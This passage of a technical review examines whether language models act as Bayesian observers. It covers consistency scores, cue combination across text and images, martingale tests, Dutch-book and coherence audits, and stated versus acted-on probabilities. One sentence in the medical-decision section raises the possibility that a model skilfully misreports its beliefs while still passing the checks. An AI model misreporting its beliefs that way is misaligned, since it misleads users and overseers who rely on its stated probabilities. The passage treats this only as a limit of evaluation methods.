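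The linear and static Bayesian observers overlap almost completely. A line with slope 0.7 and intercept 0.15 is also a Bayesian observer with prior weight 0.3 and prior mean 0.5, since 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The same conversion works for any slope between 0 and 1. The static Bayesian observer is therefore a straight line with a constrained slope, so it can never fit a set of answers more closely than the best unconstrained line. It can score better only if the comparison penalises free parameters, as Ma and colleagues' does, and it has fewer of them. Some of their Bayesian variants also rescale and shift the estimate at the end, which removes even the constraint on the slope.

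The sequential observer is easier to distinguish from a linear model because its answer depends on the preceding trials. Ma and colleagues measure evidence for Bayesian behaviour by comparing the best Bayesian model, which may be sequential, with the best linear one. A strong result may therefore mean only that recent trials influenced the answers, which could happen for many reasons. The evidence was stronger for images than for text. It was also generally stronger in more accurate models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the exception.

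Ma and colleagues anticipate this objection. They base their claim on how the fitted prior weight changes when they alter the conditions, since a fixed rule would not change. They say they do not rely on how well an observer fits answers under constant conditions, where they grant that more complex heuristics, such as switching between rules, may fit better. They also limit the claim to behaviour and do not explain how the models produce it.

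### The Bayesian Consistency Score

The Bayesian Consistency Score (BCS) counts how often the prior weight rises under five manipulations, each of which should make a Bayesian observer rely more on its prior.

| Manipulation | What changes | Input used to fit the prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal steering | The prompt describes the data as noisy and tells the model to behave like a Bayesian observer | Text and image |
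| Numerical steering | The prompt describes the data as noisy and gives the range of ten earlier values | Text and image |
| Constant blur | All images have the same blur | Image only |
| Gradual blur | The blur increases from trial to trial | Image only |
| Longer context | The prompt contains 20 earlier trials | Text and image |

For each manipulation, Ma and colleagues fit the static Bayesian observer to a language model's answers with and without the change. The model gains a point if its prior weight rises or stays the same and loses one if the weight falls. It gets zero if the new weight exceeds 0.9, because it is then nearly ignoring the stimulus. In the earlier example of a mark on a line, blur should raise the prior weight from 0.5 to 0.8. A model earns one point whether it makes that full increase or only reaches 0.51.

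A model can score at most 5 points per task, so totals over the three tasks with images range from −15 to 15. The totals below are sums of the published task scores. Fractional scores presumably come from averaging over resampled sets of trials. The two steering manipulations could contribute at most 6 points to each total. The last column is the total minus those 6 points, which is the lowest score the model can have earned from blur and context, out of 9.

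| Model | Line ratio | Marker | Maze | Total | Least possible from blur and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
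| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | −2.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −5.3 |

Every total is positive, but some could easily be due to chance. If each of the 15 shifts were equally likely to go up or down, a total of 11 or more would occur about once in 270 tries, 7 or more about once in 17, and 5 or more about once in seven. GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick stand out by this comparison, but the bottom four models do not. The comparison favors the models because several manipulations share a baseline. If the baseline prior weight happened to come out too low, all the shifts measured from it would tend to look like successes.

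The scores also vary widely between tasks. Qwen2.5 VL 32B earned full marks on the marker task and −2.0 on the line ratio task, although both involve judging lengths along a line. A model that generally weights sources by their precision should not reverse direction between them. Ma and colleagues say that capable models "often" adapt in Bayes-consistent ways, which fairly describes the table. The table does not support a claim about language models in general, or about the stronger models of late 2026, which they did not test.

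### Shifts without an instruction

Verbal steering is an instruction, so it cannot show what models do without one. Numerical steering does not mention Bayes, but it warns of noise and supplies a range to use as a prior. A model that then keeps its answers closer to that range is using information sensibly, but a model trained to follow prompts would be expected to do the same. The models relied heavily on the stated range. Recent trials influenced their answers much less once they had it, and their errors grew when the researchers deliberately gave them a wrong one.

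Only the blur and context manipulations therefore test uninstructed behaviour. Ma and colleagues report the score by task, not by manipulation, so the share that these three manipulations contributed is unknown, but the last column of the table gives a lower limit. GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick must have earned at least 5.9 and 4.9, respectively, of the 9 available points without an instruction. For the other seven models, steering could account for all or nearly all of the total.

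The conclusion is firmer for the marker task, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen2.5 VL 32B all scored 5.0. That score means every manipulation moved the prior weight in the right direction or left it unchanged, so all three models passed the blur and context tests.

The context test is the weaker of the two because the expected effect is small. If the values in a session have a standard deviation of 0.1, and an observer knows this spread but has to learn the mean from earlier trials, the variance of its prediction for the next value after n trials is 0.01 × (1 + 1/n). Going from 10 to 20 trials reduces this variance from 0.0110 to 0.0105. If the measurement also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the prior weight should rise from 0.476 to 0.488. Checking only the direction of the shift can hardly detect so small a change reliably. A longer record also contains more of the model's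 own answers, and the fitted prior weight could rise because the model imitates them.

Blur should have a much larger effect, but the score has another weakness. All five manipulations should raise the prior weight, so a model that leans towards the middle whenever the task becomes unusual or difficult would earn a perfect score. Ruling this out requires a change that should lower the prior weight. Ma and colleagues tested one by cutting the record to three earlier trials, but they left it out of the score.

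The BCS can detect Bayes-consistent shifts, but it counts only their directions, so a model with a perfect score could still shift too little and weight its prior badly. The fit also cannot determine how precisely each model perceives the stimulus, because the prior weight depends only on the ratio of the prior's precision to that of the model's perception. An experiment that measures the two precisions separately avoids this problem.

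### Combining text and images

A model that receives a text and an image of the same stimulus has two measurements to combine. The best linear combination, used here as the reference, weights each by its precision. Ma and colleagues estimated these precisions from the model's answers to text alone and to images alone, then compared the model's error on the combined input with the reference's error. Their efficiency score is the reference's error divided by the model's, so a value below 1 means the model did worse than the reference.

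GPT-5 Mini scored poorly, especially in the maze task. Its normalised error there was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone. Treating these errors as standard deviations gives precisions of 10,000 and 25, so the image should get about 0.25% of the weight (25 ÷ 10,025). GPT-5 Mini should therefore have nearly ignored the image, but the image still affected its answers.

This mistake may have little practical effect. If the model gave the image 10% of the weight and the errors were independent, its error would be about 0.022. That is more than double the error with text alone, and it would lower the efficiency score to about 0.46, but it is still a ninth of the error with the image alone. The result is more informative about strategy than about accuracy, since the model with the highest consistency score gave a much weaker source more than the tiny weight it deserved. Ma and colleagues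 warn that a benchmark that measures only accuracy could favour models that handle noise badly.

Blurring the image gave a more favourable result. In the line-ratio task, many of the models gave the image less weight when it was blurred and the text was still clear, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. This is a shift between two sources that the model is given, whereas the blur component of the BCS uses images alone and measures a shift towards the prior.

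Llama 4 Maverick did better than the Bayesian reference, and in all three tasks it was most accurate when given both sources. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combines cues more efficiently than some biological systems, including humans. However, the reference is optimal only among linear combinations, and only if the noise is Gaussian. The reference also combines two finished answers, while the model receives both inputs at once and can use one to interpret the other. A full Bayesian observer could do this too, so beating the reference doesn't show whether the model follows Bayes' rule.

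One version of the reference is also easy to beat in some cases because it infers reliability from the variance of a model's answers. A model that answers 0.5 to every image has zero variance, which would make the image look perfectly reliable. A second version avoids this by first correcting the answers from each source against the true values. The efficiency score averages the two versions.

Ma and colleagues also tried to predict Llama 4 Maverick's answers when it had the sources together, using its answers from each source alone. A random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, predicted these better than any linear rule. Ma and colleagues conclude that Maverick combines the sources non-linearly.

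The overall benchmark score is the average of accuracy, efficiency and consistency, and Llama 4 Maverick came first. The benchmark rescales consistency totals from a range of −15 to 15 to a range of 0 to 1, so a model whose prior weight moves at random would get about 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's consistency total of 0.7 becomes 0.52.

### Tests by other researchers

Ma and colleagues released their paper on 2 December 2025, and no revision or direct replication appears to have followed. The closest thing to a replication is an experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), which also uses a marker on a line. The experiment measures the size of the shifts as well as their direction.

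Xie and Alanwar gave the model an image and a sentence about the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob, at six levels of visual noise. The sentence gave the position as an interval, also at six levels, from an exact value to a range half as long as the line. On some trials the two sources disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10, and they could tell from the model's answer how much weight it had given each. They measured the precision of each source from the model's errors when it had only that source. They could then calculate the ideal image weight for all 36 combinations of noise levels and compare it with the actual weight. A slope of 1 between actual and ideal weight would mean that the actual weight changed as much as the ideal one.

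All six models shifted in the right direction, but by very different amounts. The slope was 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.43 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.35 for InternVL3.5-8B, 0.25 for Idefics3-8B and 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal. These slopes are based on treating every position in the stated interval as equally likely, which matches the wording of the sentences. With a Gaussian distribution instead, the slopes are higher, and two reach 0.99.

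Phi-4-multimodal was also tested in the psychophysics BayesBench, where its BCS of 5.5 is the fifth highest. The two experiments measure different weights, one between a prior and a measurement and the other between two measurements. Even so, a model that shifts in the right direction by only a ninth of the ideal amount illustrates that counting the signs of shifts can miss large errors in their size.

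The prompt told the models to combine the sources, so Xie and Alanwar repeated the test on five models without that instruction. The slopes were 0.71, 0.58, 0.52, 0.21 and 0.29. The shifts therefore do not depend on the instruction, and this experiment is a better test of that than the BCS.

The individual answers look less like weighted averages. Between 39% and 78% of them, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. A model can thus have an average image weight of 0.3 by giving that midpoint on most trials and using the image on the rest, whereas a Bayesian observer would combine the text and the image on every trial. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made the image much harder to read, five models gave the image an average weight of 0.07 or less. The ideal weight was between 0.02 and 0.20.

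In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs to conflict with what models had learned in training, for example by turning a banana purple. They then asked for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". On clear images, naming the object made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. As the colour in the photographs was reduced in steps, the relative effect of the name grew in five of the six models, from 6–12% on the clear image to 10–36% at the fourth step. Bayes' rule requires a shift in this direction, because the prior should count for more as the evidence weakens. It is unknown whether the effect grew by the right amount, because Xie and Alanwar's Bayesian prediction for these models failed a calibration check.

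### Predicting answers to conflicting evidence

A stricter test is to predict answers under conditions not used in the fitting. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) ran this test on four models that accept text and images. In each of 2,765 examples, a passage and an image supported different answers to a question. The passage might describe a grey sky while the image showed a blue one. The researchers blurred the image at six levels and replaced anywhere from none to all of the passage's words with random ones. The prompt did not mention this noise or ask the model to weigh the sources.

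They worked with log odds, in which independent pieces of evidence add up. For each example they measured the model's preference between the two answers with only the question, with the passage, and with the image. The change from the first preference is the evidence that each source supplies. Their rule for the preference with both sources is:

log odds = prior + text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence

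Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1 if the sources are independent given the answer. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each model and dataset, using only examples in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the preferences in new examples in which both sources were degraded. The table gives the share of the variation in preferences that each rule explained.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
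|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |

A rule that adds the evidence with fitted weights clearly beats one that follows the more confident source, so the models do use both sources. When the researchers damaged the inputs in other ways, by blacking out parts of the image and making the passage vaguer, the old weights predicted the answers almost as well as newly fitted ones. In a related comparison, a random forest improved on the rule by at most 0.015. These four models therefore show little of the non-linear combination that Ma and colleagues found in Llama 4 Maverick, though the models and tasks differ.

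The fitted weights differ from those of an ideal observer, which would be 1. In Qwen3.5-4B, on questions about scanned documents, they were 0.54 for text and 0.82 for images. With undamaged inputs, the text evidence averaged 4.36 log odds in favour of the passage's answer, and the image evidence averaged 3.03 against it. Adding these at full weight to the small prior of 0.17 gives log odds of 1.50, or an 82% probability for the passage's answer. With the fitted weights, the probability is about 51%. Noise in measuring the evidence may explain some of the shortfall from 1, because most of the weights are higher when fitted to averages over many examples.

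This analysis takes the evidence from the model's own answers to each source alone, then tests whether those answers are consistent with its answer to both sources together. This is closer to a test of coherence than of posterior accuracy. The rule could still predict the model's combined answers well even if blur reduced its confidence in an image by far too little.

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) measured how far models shift when one of two conflicting sources is damaged. They paired a picture of one arithmetic problem with the text of another, and charts with written reports that contradicted them. In every dataset, six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters shifted, on average, away from the damaged source. The size of the shift depended on the task. With arithmetic problems, LLaVA-1.6-7B moved about 100 times as far when the text was damaged as when the image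 was (0.645 against 0.006 on the researchers' scale). With charts, all six models moved further when the image was damaged, as did two newer and larger models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

A Bayesian observer should respond to the loss of information, whichever source it comes from. Ghosh and colleagues therefore adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced the model's accuracy when it had only that source. The asymmetry still reversed between the arithmetic problems and the charts, which precision weighting alone does not explain. Accuracy only approximates how much usable information remains, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

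Some older models show weaker effects. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) fitted a cue-combination rule to answers about images that varied in blur, noise and size. The precision of the image clearly influenced the answers of BakLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT but not those of LLaVA-1.5. When the researchers measured the strength of the image evidence directly, the rule could barely predict answers outside the data used to fit it.

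## Tests of order and coherence that models fail

Every Bayesian observer, whatever its prior, must satisfy certain conditions, and checking these is a stricter test than the estimation experiments. The best-known conditions concern the order in which data arrive and whether the probabilities of related events are consistent with each other. Language models violate both, which is the strongest evidence against calling them Bayesian. How much this matters depends on the size of the violations, but many of the tests show only whether one occurred.

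### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Observations are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. For example, seven heads followed by three tails is as probable as any other sequence of coin flips with seven heads and three tails. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because yesterday's temperature is a better guide to today's than one from six months ago.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a forecaster treats an endless sequence as exchangeable, its forecasts match those of a Bayesian observer who has some prior over a hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias, and regards the observations as independent once that quantity is known. The converse also holds. The forecaster does not have to represent a prior internally. For data of this type, a test of exchangeability therefore checks whether any prior could have produced the forecasts.

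Nobody can check every ordering, so researchers check a consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property. It requires that the forecast for the next observation equal the forecast for any later one. Suppose an observer who considers every bias equally probable has seen 7 heads in 10 flips. The posterior predictive for heads is (7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 2/3. The observer now imagines flip 11. With probability 2/3 it lands heads, and the forecast for flip 12 becomes 9/13. With probability 1/3 it lands tails, and the forecast becomes 8/13. The average is

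2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

Each imagined flip moves the forecast, but the changes average to zero because imagining data supplies no information. A forecaster that went from 2/3 to 0.75 after an imagined head and to 0.65 after an imagined tail would have an average forecast of 0.72 for flip 12, so its confidence in heads would have grown without new evidence.

Passing this test proves less than failing it, because a forecaster can satisfy the martingale property and still make forecasts that depend on the order of the data. Suppose a forecaster moves its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each tail. From 2/3 it goes to 0.7 or 0.6, and the probability-weighted average is again 2/3. But it gives recent flips more weight than old ones.

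### The 2024 martingale tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property experimentally in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their motivating example is a drug company that tests a headache treatment on 100 patients. After 50 results, the company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 many times, and uses the completed trials to decide whether to stop early. If the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for patient 51 can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its predictions by querying itself.

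The experiments used three kinds of artificial data. The first was a series of coin flips with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second was a series of numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1. The third was a list of patients described in words, where the probability of having a disease was 0.7 for patients with a certain symptom and 0.3 for those without it. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 with 2.7 and 170 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model read the data and then generated many continuations.

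Falck and colleagues checked whether the average generated value stayed the same throughout a continuation. They also checked whether a generated value was as strongly related to distant later values as to the next one. A model that tends to copy its last output would fail the second check. They compared both results with the range a Bayesian observer would produce under the same procedure.

After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian range for continuations of 25 flips. The main exception was GPT-4, which fell outside the range for coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Violations were more frequent with continuations of 100 flips. On the Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property even with short continuations, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on the patient data.

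Falck and colleagues also tested whether models' uncertainty shrinks at the correct rate. A Bayesian observer's uncertainty about a coin's bias, measured as a standard deviation, should halve when the number of flips quadruples. For a fair coin, it is about 0.1 after 25 flips and 0.05 after 100. They estimated each model's uncertainty from how much the frequency of heads varied between its continuations. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 this spread shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. GPT-3 170B and Mistral 7B came closer to the correct rate. One would expect slow shrinkage from a forecaster that discounts old flips, and the martingale checks can miss such discounting.

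Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is right for an exact Bayesian observer of exchangeable data, but long continuations are a harsh test of an approximate one. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step, for instance by slipping into a repeating pattern, will do so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and they emphasise short continuations and remove outliers to address it. The violations on the Gaussian data are therefore stronger evidence than the drift in long series of coin flips.

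The tests also assume that the model treats the data as exchangeable. If it instead allowed for a change in the source, its predictions could reasonably depend on the order of the data. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not show how current models would do.

### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and ask what the violations cost. They measure the cost as excess log loss over a Bayesian observer, which equals the KL divergence between the two forecasts. Their main theorem concerns data whose order is irrelevant but which the model must read in some order:

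average excess loss of one ordering = excess loss of the averaged forecast + order-averaging gain

The averaged forecast is the mean of the model's forecasts over the possible orderings. The gain is never negative, and it is zero if order has no effect on the forecasts.

Suppose the correct forecast is 2/3, and the model gives 0.55 for half of the orderings and 0.75 for the rest. The excess losses are 0.041 and 0.025 bits, an average of 0.033. Averaging the forecasts gives 0.65, which has an excess loss of only 0.001 bits. Using a single ordering therefore accounts for 0.032 bits, nearly all of the average excess loss.

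The theorem holds for any forecaster, even a bad one, so it cannot show that language models are Bayesian on average, and the evidence for that claim comes from measurements. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B sequences of two or four symbols and compared the models' probabilities for the next symbol with exact Bayesian forecasts. Before the comparison, they mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the models' probabilities to prevent extreme losses. The table gives the divergence from the Bayesian forecast, in bits, after 256 observations.

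| Task and model | One ordering | Averaged over orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Two symbols, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Four symbols, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Four symbols, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The two columns measure the KL divergence in opposite directions, which should matter little for differences this small. Averaging reduced the divergence by a factor of roughly five to eleven. But with only four observations of four symbols, even the averaged forecasts were 0.12 to 0.13 bits from the Bayesian ones.

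Chlon and colleagues also tested whether a non-Bayesian rule could explain the forecasts. The rule predicts each symbol with the frequency it has had so far, so after four heads in a row it gives tails zero probability. The models' averaged forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones by 0.13 to 0.15 bits after four coin flips, but the difference vanished by 256 flips. When the researchers added one to each count before computing the frequencies, the models' forecasts were about as close to the rule's as to the Bayesian ones. This is expected, because a Bayesian observer with a uniform prior also adds one to each count. The result shows that the models give some probability to symbols they have not yet seen, but it does not single out one prior.

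The order effects come mainly from the way transformers mark positions. When the researchers restarted the position numbers for each example in Qwen2.5-7B's prompt, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of 21, although predictions became slightly worse. Small transformers trained without any position signal gave the same forecast for every ordering. Removing position information does not help in every task, though. In a task where the first example was the relevant one, restarting the numbers raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

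The defence only partly holds for a user with a single ordering. In the two-symbol task, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts from one ordering were off by about 4 percentage points on average. Errors of this size add little log loss, but after 256 flips of a fair coin, a Bayesian observer's uncertainty about the bias is only about 3 points. A single forecast can therefore be less precise than the data allow. If the user knows that order is irrelevant, shuffling the data and averaging several forecasts recovers most of the lost precision, though it requires several queries.

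In practical tasks, the gain from averaging over several orderings instead of using one varies. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The effect was larger when the model had to answer from retrieved text passages, where averaging raised the probability of the correct tokens by about 11% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 1% in Llama-3.1-8B.

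The reply also doesn't address the clinical trial example. Chlon and colleagues score the model's forecast of the next observation given real data, but the drug company needs the model to generate 50 patients in sequence, conditioning on its own output. A small excess loss at each step doesn't rule out a systematic drift over many steps.

### Repeated answers to one question

*From Drift to Coherence* applied the martingale test, previously used on coin flips, to multiple-choice questions. The researchers prompted Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, and read the probability of every option directly from the model at each step. Since the model received no new information about the question, these probabilities should have stayed the same on average.

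The model's forecasts shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers the model had given independently into the prompt removed most of this early drift. Further training that made early forecasts match later ones also removed most of it, and the two methods worked best together.

The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that the probabilities a model eventually settles on are its true belief. On a test of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when it answered once, but its settled answers without the five starting answers were right 50% of the time. On two other tests, accuracy fell from 61% to 46% and from 81% to 63%. With the five starting answers, accuracy returned to the level of a single direct answer. A simpler explanation is that the model imitates whatever answers are already in the prompt,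 so its probabilities become stable once the prompt contains enough answers, whether or not those answers are good.

Reducing the drift did not reliably improve calibration. On the common-sense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points for direct answers, 20 points with five starting answers, and 7 points with both five starting answers and the additional training. The researchers note that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

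### Audits of stated probabilities

Other tests ask a model for the probabilities of several related events and check whether they fit together. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, using 24 pairs of events such as rain and cold on a random day in England. One of their checks was

P(rain) + P(cold without rain) − P(rain or cold) = 0

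All four models violated such identities in the human-like pattern already mentioned for GPT-4, and the larger model in each family did so less.

The pattern suggests that the answers are pulled towards 0.5. Suppose the three true probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, so that the first two minus the third equals 0. If each answer moves a fifth of the way to 0.5, the answers are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the result is 0.10 instead. Identities with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms still equal zero because the pulls cancel. The models' answers roughly matched this.

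One explanation of the pull is itself Bayesian. Suppose an observer imagines eight days in England, counts the rainy ones and combines the count with a uniform prior. On average, this would move each answer a fifth of the way towards 50%. The observer applies Bayes' rule to each question separately, yet the answers are incoherent together. Zhu and Griffiths favour this explanation, but acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random errors distort the imagined samples, fits the models' answers about equally well.

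Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasts of real events, such as whether a film would score 95% or higher on Rotten Tomatoes. They tested whether the probabilities of exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility add up to one, whether two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, and whether an event is at least as probable as any narrower one it includes. A model breaks the third rule if it gives a score of at least 95% a probability of 0.30 but a score of at least 90% only 0.25. Someone can then sell the model a ticket that pays 1 if the film scores at least 95%, for 0.30, and buy from it a ticket that pays 1 if the film scores at least 90%, for 0.25. The model loses at least 0.05 whatever the film scores.

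Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each answered questions on ten scenarios per rule. Violation rates were mostly above 50% when the questions came in separate chats. When all the questions came in one chat, the rates fell for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma. With so few scenarios, Gemma's true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a stable representation across conversations. Within one chat, a model can see its earlier answers, so it could pass by making up its first number and adjusting the rest to match. The test in separate chats is therefore better evidence about whether a model assigns stable probabilities to the events, and most models failed it.

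However, even a tiny discrepancy is enough for a Dutch book. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured how far seven recent models depart from the law of total probability, again asking each question in a separate conversation. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and puts the probability that the source is careful at 0.7. It also puts the probability that a report is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model answers 0.70 when asked directly, the gap is 0.42 in log odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

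Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings. A gap that changes sign with the wording is noise, which averaging would reduce, while one that persists in every wording is a stable inconsistency. The table gives his results in log odds.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
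| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. The average gap corresponds to 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The persistent gap was distinguishable from zero in GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on artificial problems that stated every number. The largest gaps came from problems that described reliability in words and asked about a claim with several linked parts.

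Potash's result looks much better for the models than the Dutch-book test, but the two are compatible, because even a gap as small as 1.5 percentage points allows a Dutch book. Potash's models are also mostly newer, and his prompts contained all the evidence needed for an answer, unlike open questions about future events. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the models it tested were rarely exactly coherent, but that their probabilities generally needed only modest adjustments to become so.

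Coherence and accuracy were only loosely related in Potash's data. Within each model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, because two answers that disagree cannot both be right. Even in the most coherent models, the average error was at least three times the average gap, so most of their error would remain if they were perfectly coherent.

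Updating beliefs coherently can even reduce accuracy. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having a model revise its beliefs. They measured how far the model's updates deviated from Bayesian ones, a quantity they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic and often led to better results on the task.

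The earlier urn example shows how this can happen. The model was wrong about the urns' contents, so its coherent answer was 50% when the correct one was 67%. If a heuristic moved the model's answer to 60%, the answer would be less coherent but closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. Their finding also means that imposing Bayes' rule on a model's stated probabilities can make its decisions worse.

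### Whether stated probabilities guide action

These audits reveal something about a model's beliefs only if the probabilities it states reflect those beliefs. Yamin and colleagues tested this in the study described earlier, which compared models' stated probabilities with their clinical decisions. It covered 200 cases of each of four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and they could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer.

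If a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability of having a condition but diagnoses it in only one group, and that group turns out to be ill more often, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out. A statistical test found such unreported information in all 16 combinations of model and problem. To estimate how much information was left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted the patients' true conditions from the stated probabilities alone, then from the probabilities and the decisions together. Adding the decisions reduced the squared error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

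A belief should also influence choices. As the stated probability of a disease rises, a model should shift towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. In nine of the 16 combinations, the choices clearly shifted this way. In six, they were consistent with such a shift but did not establish it, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, they went against it. These checks make no assumption about how a model values different outcomes, so unusual preferences cannot explain a failure. Passing them shows only that the model's behaviour on those cases is consistent with holding the stated belief, and a model that skilfully misreported its beliefs could also pass.

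Stated probabilities may also not fully reflect the information inside a model. In games where players infer hidden facts over many rounds, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs in the early rounds. Bayesian updating then deteriorated as the games went on. An audit of stated probabilities could therefore underestimate how well a model updates at first, but this would not explain the later decline.

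Finally, Yamin and colleagues used a version of the law of total probability to check whether the same medical probabilities were coherent. The models were usually much less coherent than a conventional statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the most coherent. Models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily do well on this test, so a model can act on the probabilities it states even when they contradict one another.

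## Updating when the source of the data changes

The martingale test and other tests of order assume that the data come from one unchanging source. If the source may change, Bayes' rule requires a forecaster to give more weight to recent observations, so a language model that seems to forget could still be a Bayesian observer whose prior allows for change. To test this, researchers need to know how such an observer would behave, which depends on the kind of change it expects.

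### Three ideal observers

For example, a series of numbers might have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. After 1,000 numbers, the mean jumps to 700 while the standard deviation stays the same.

A stationary observer assumes that the centre never moves. With a weak prior, its estimate is the plain average of all the numbers so far. After 100 numbers from the new source, this is

(1,000 × 300 + 100 × 700) ÷ 1,100 = 336

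A Kalman filter, the sequential observer in Ma and colleagues' analysis, expects the centre to drift a little at every step. Its update rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observation − old estimate)

gain = variance of the estimate ÷ (variance of the estimate + noise variance)

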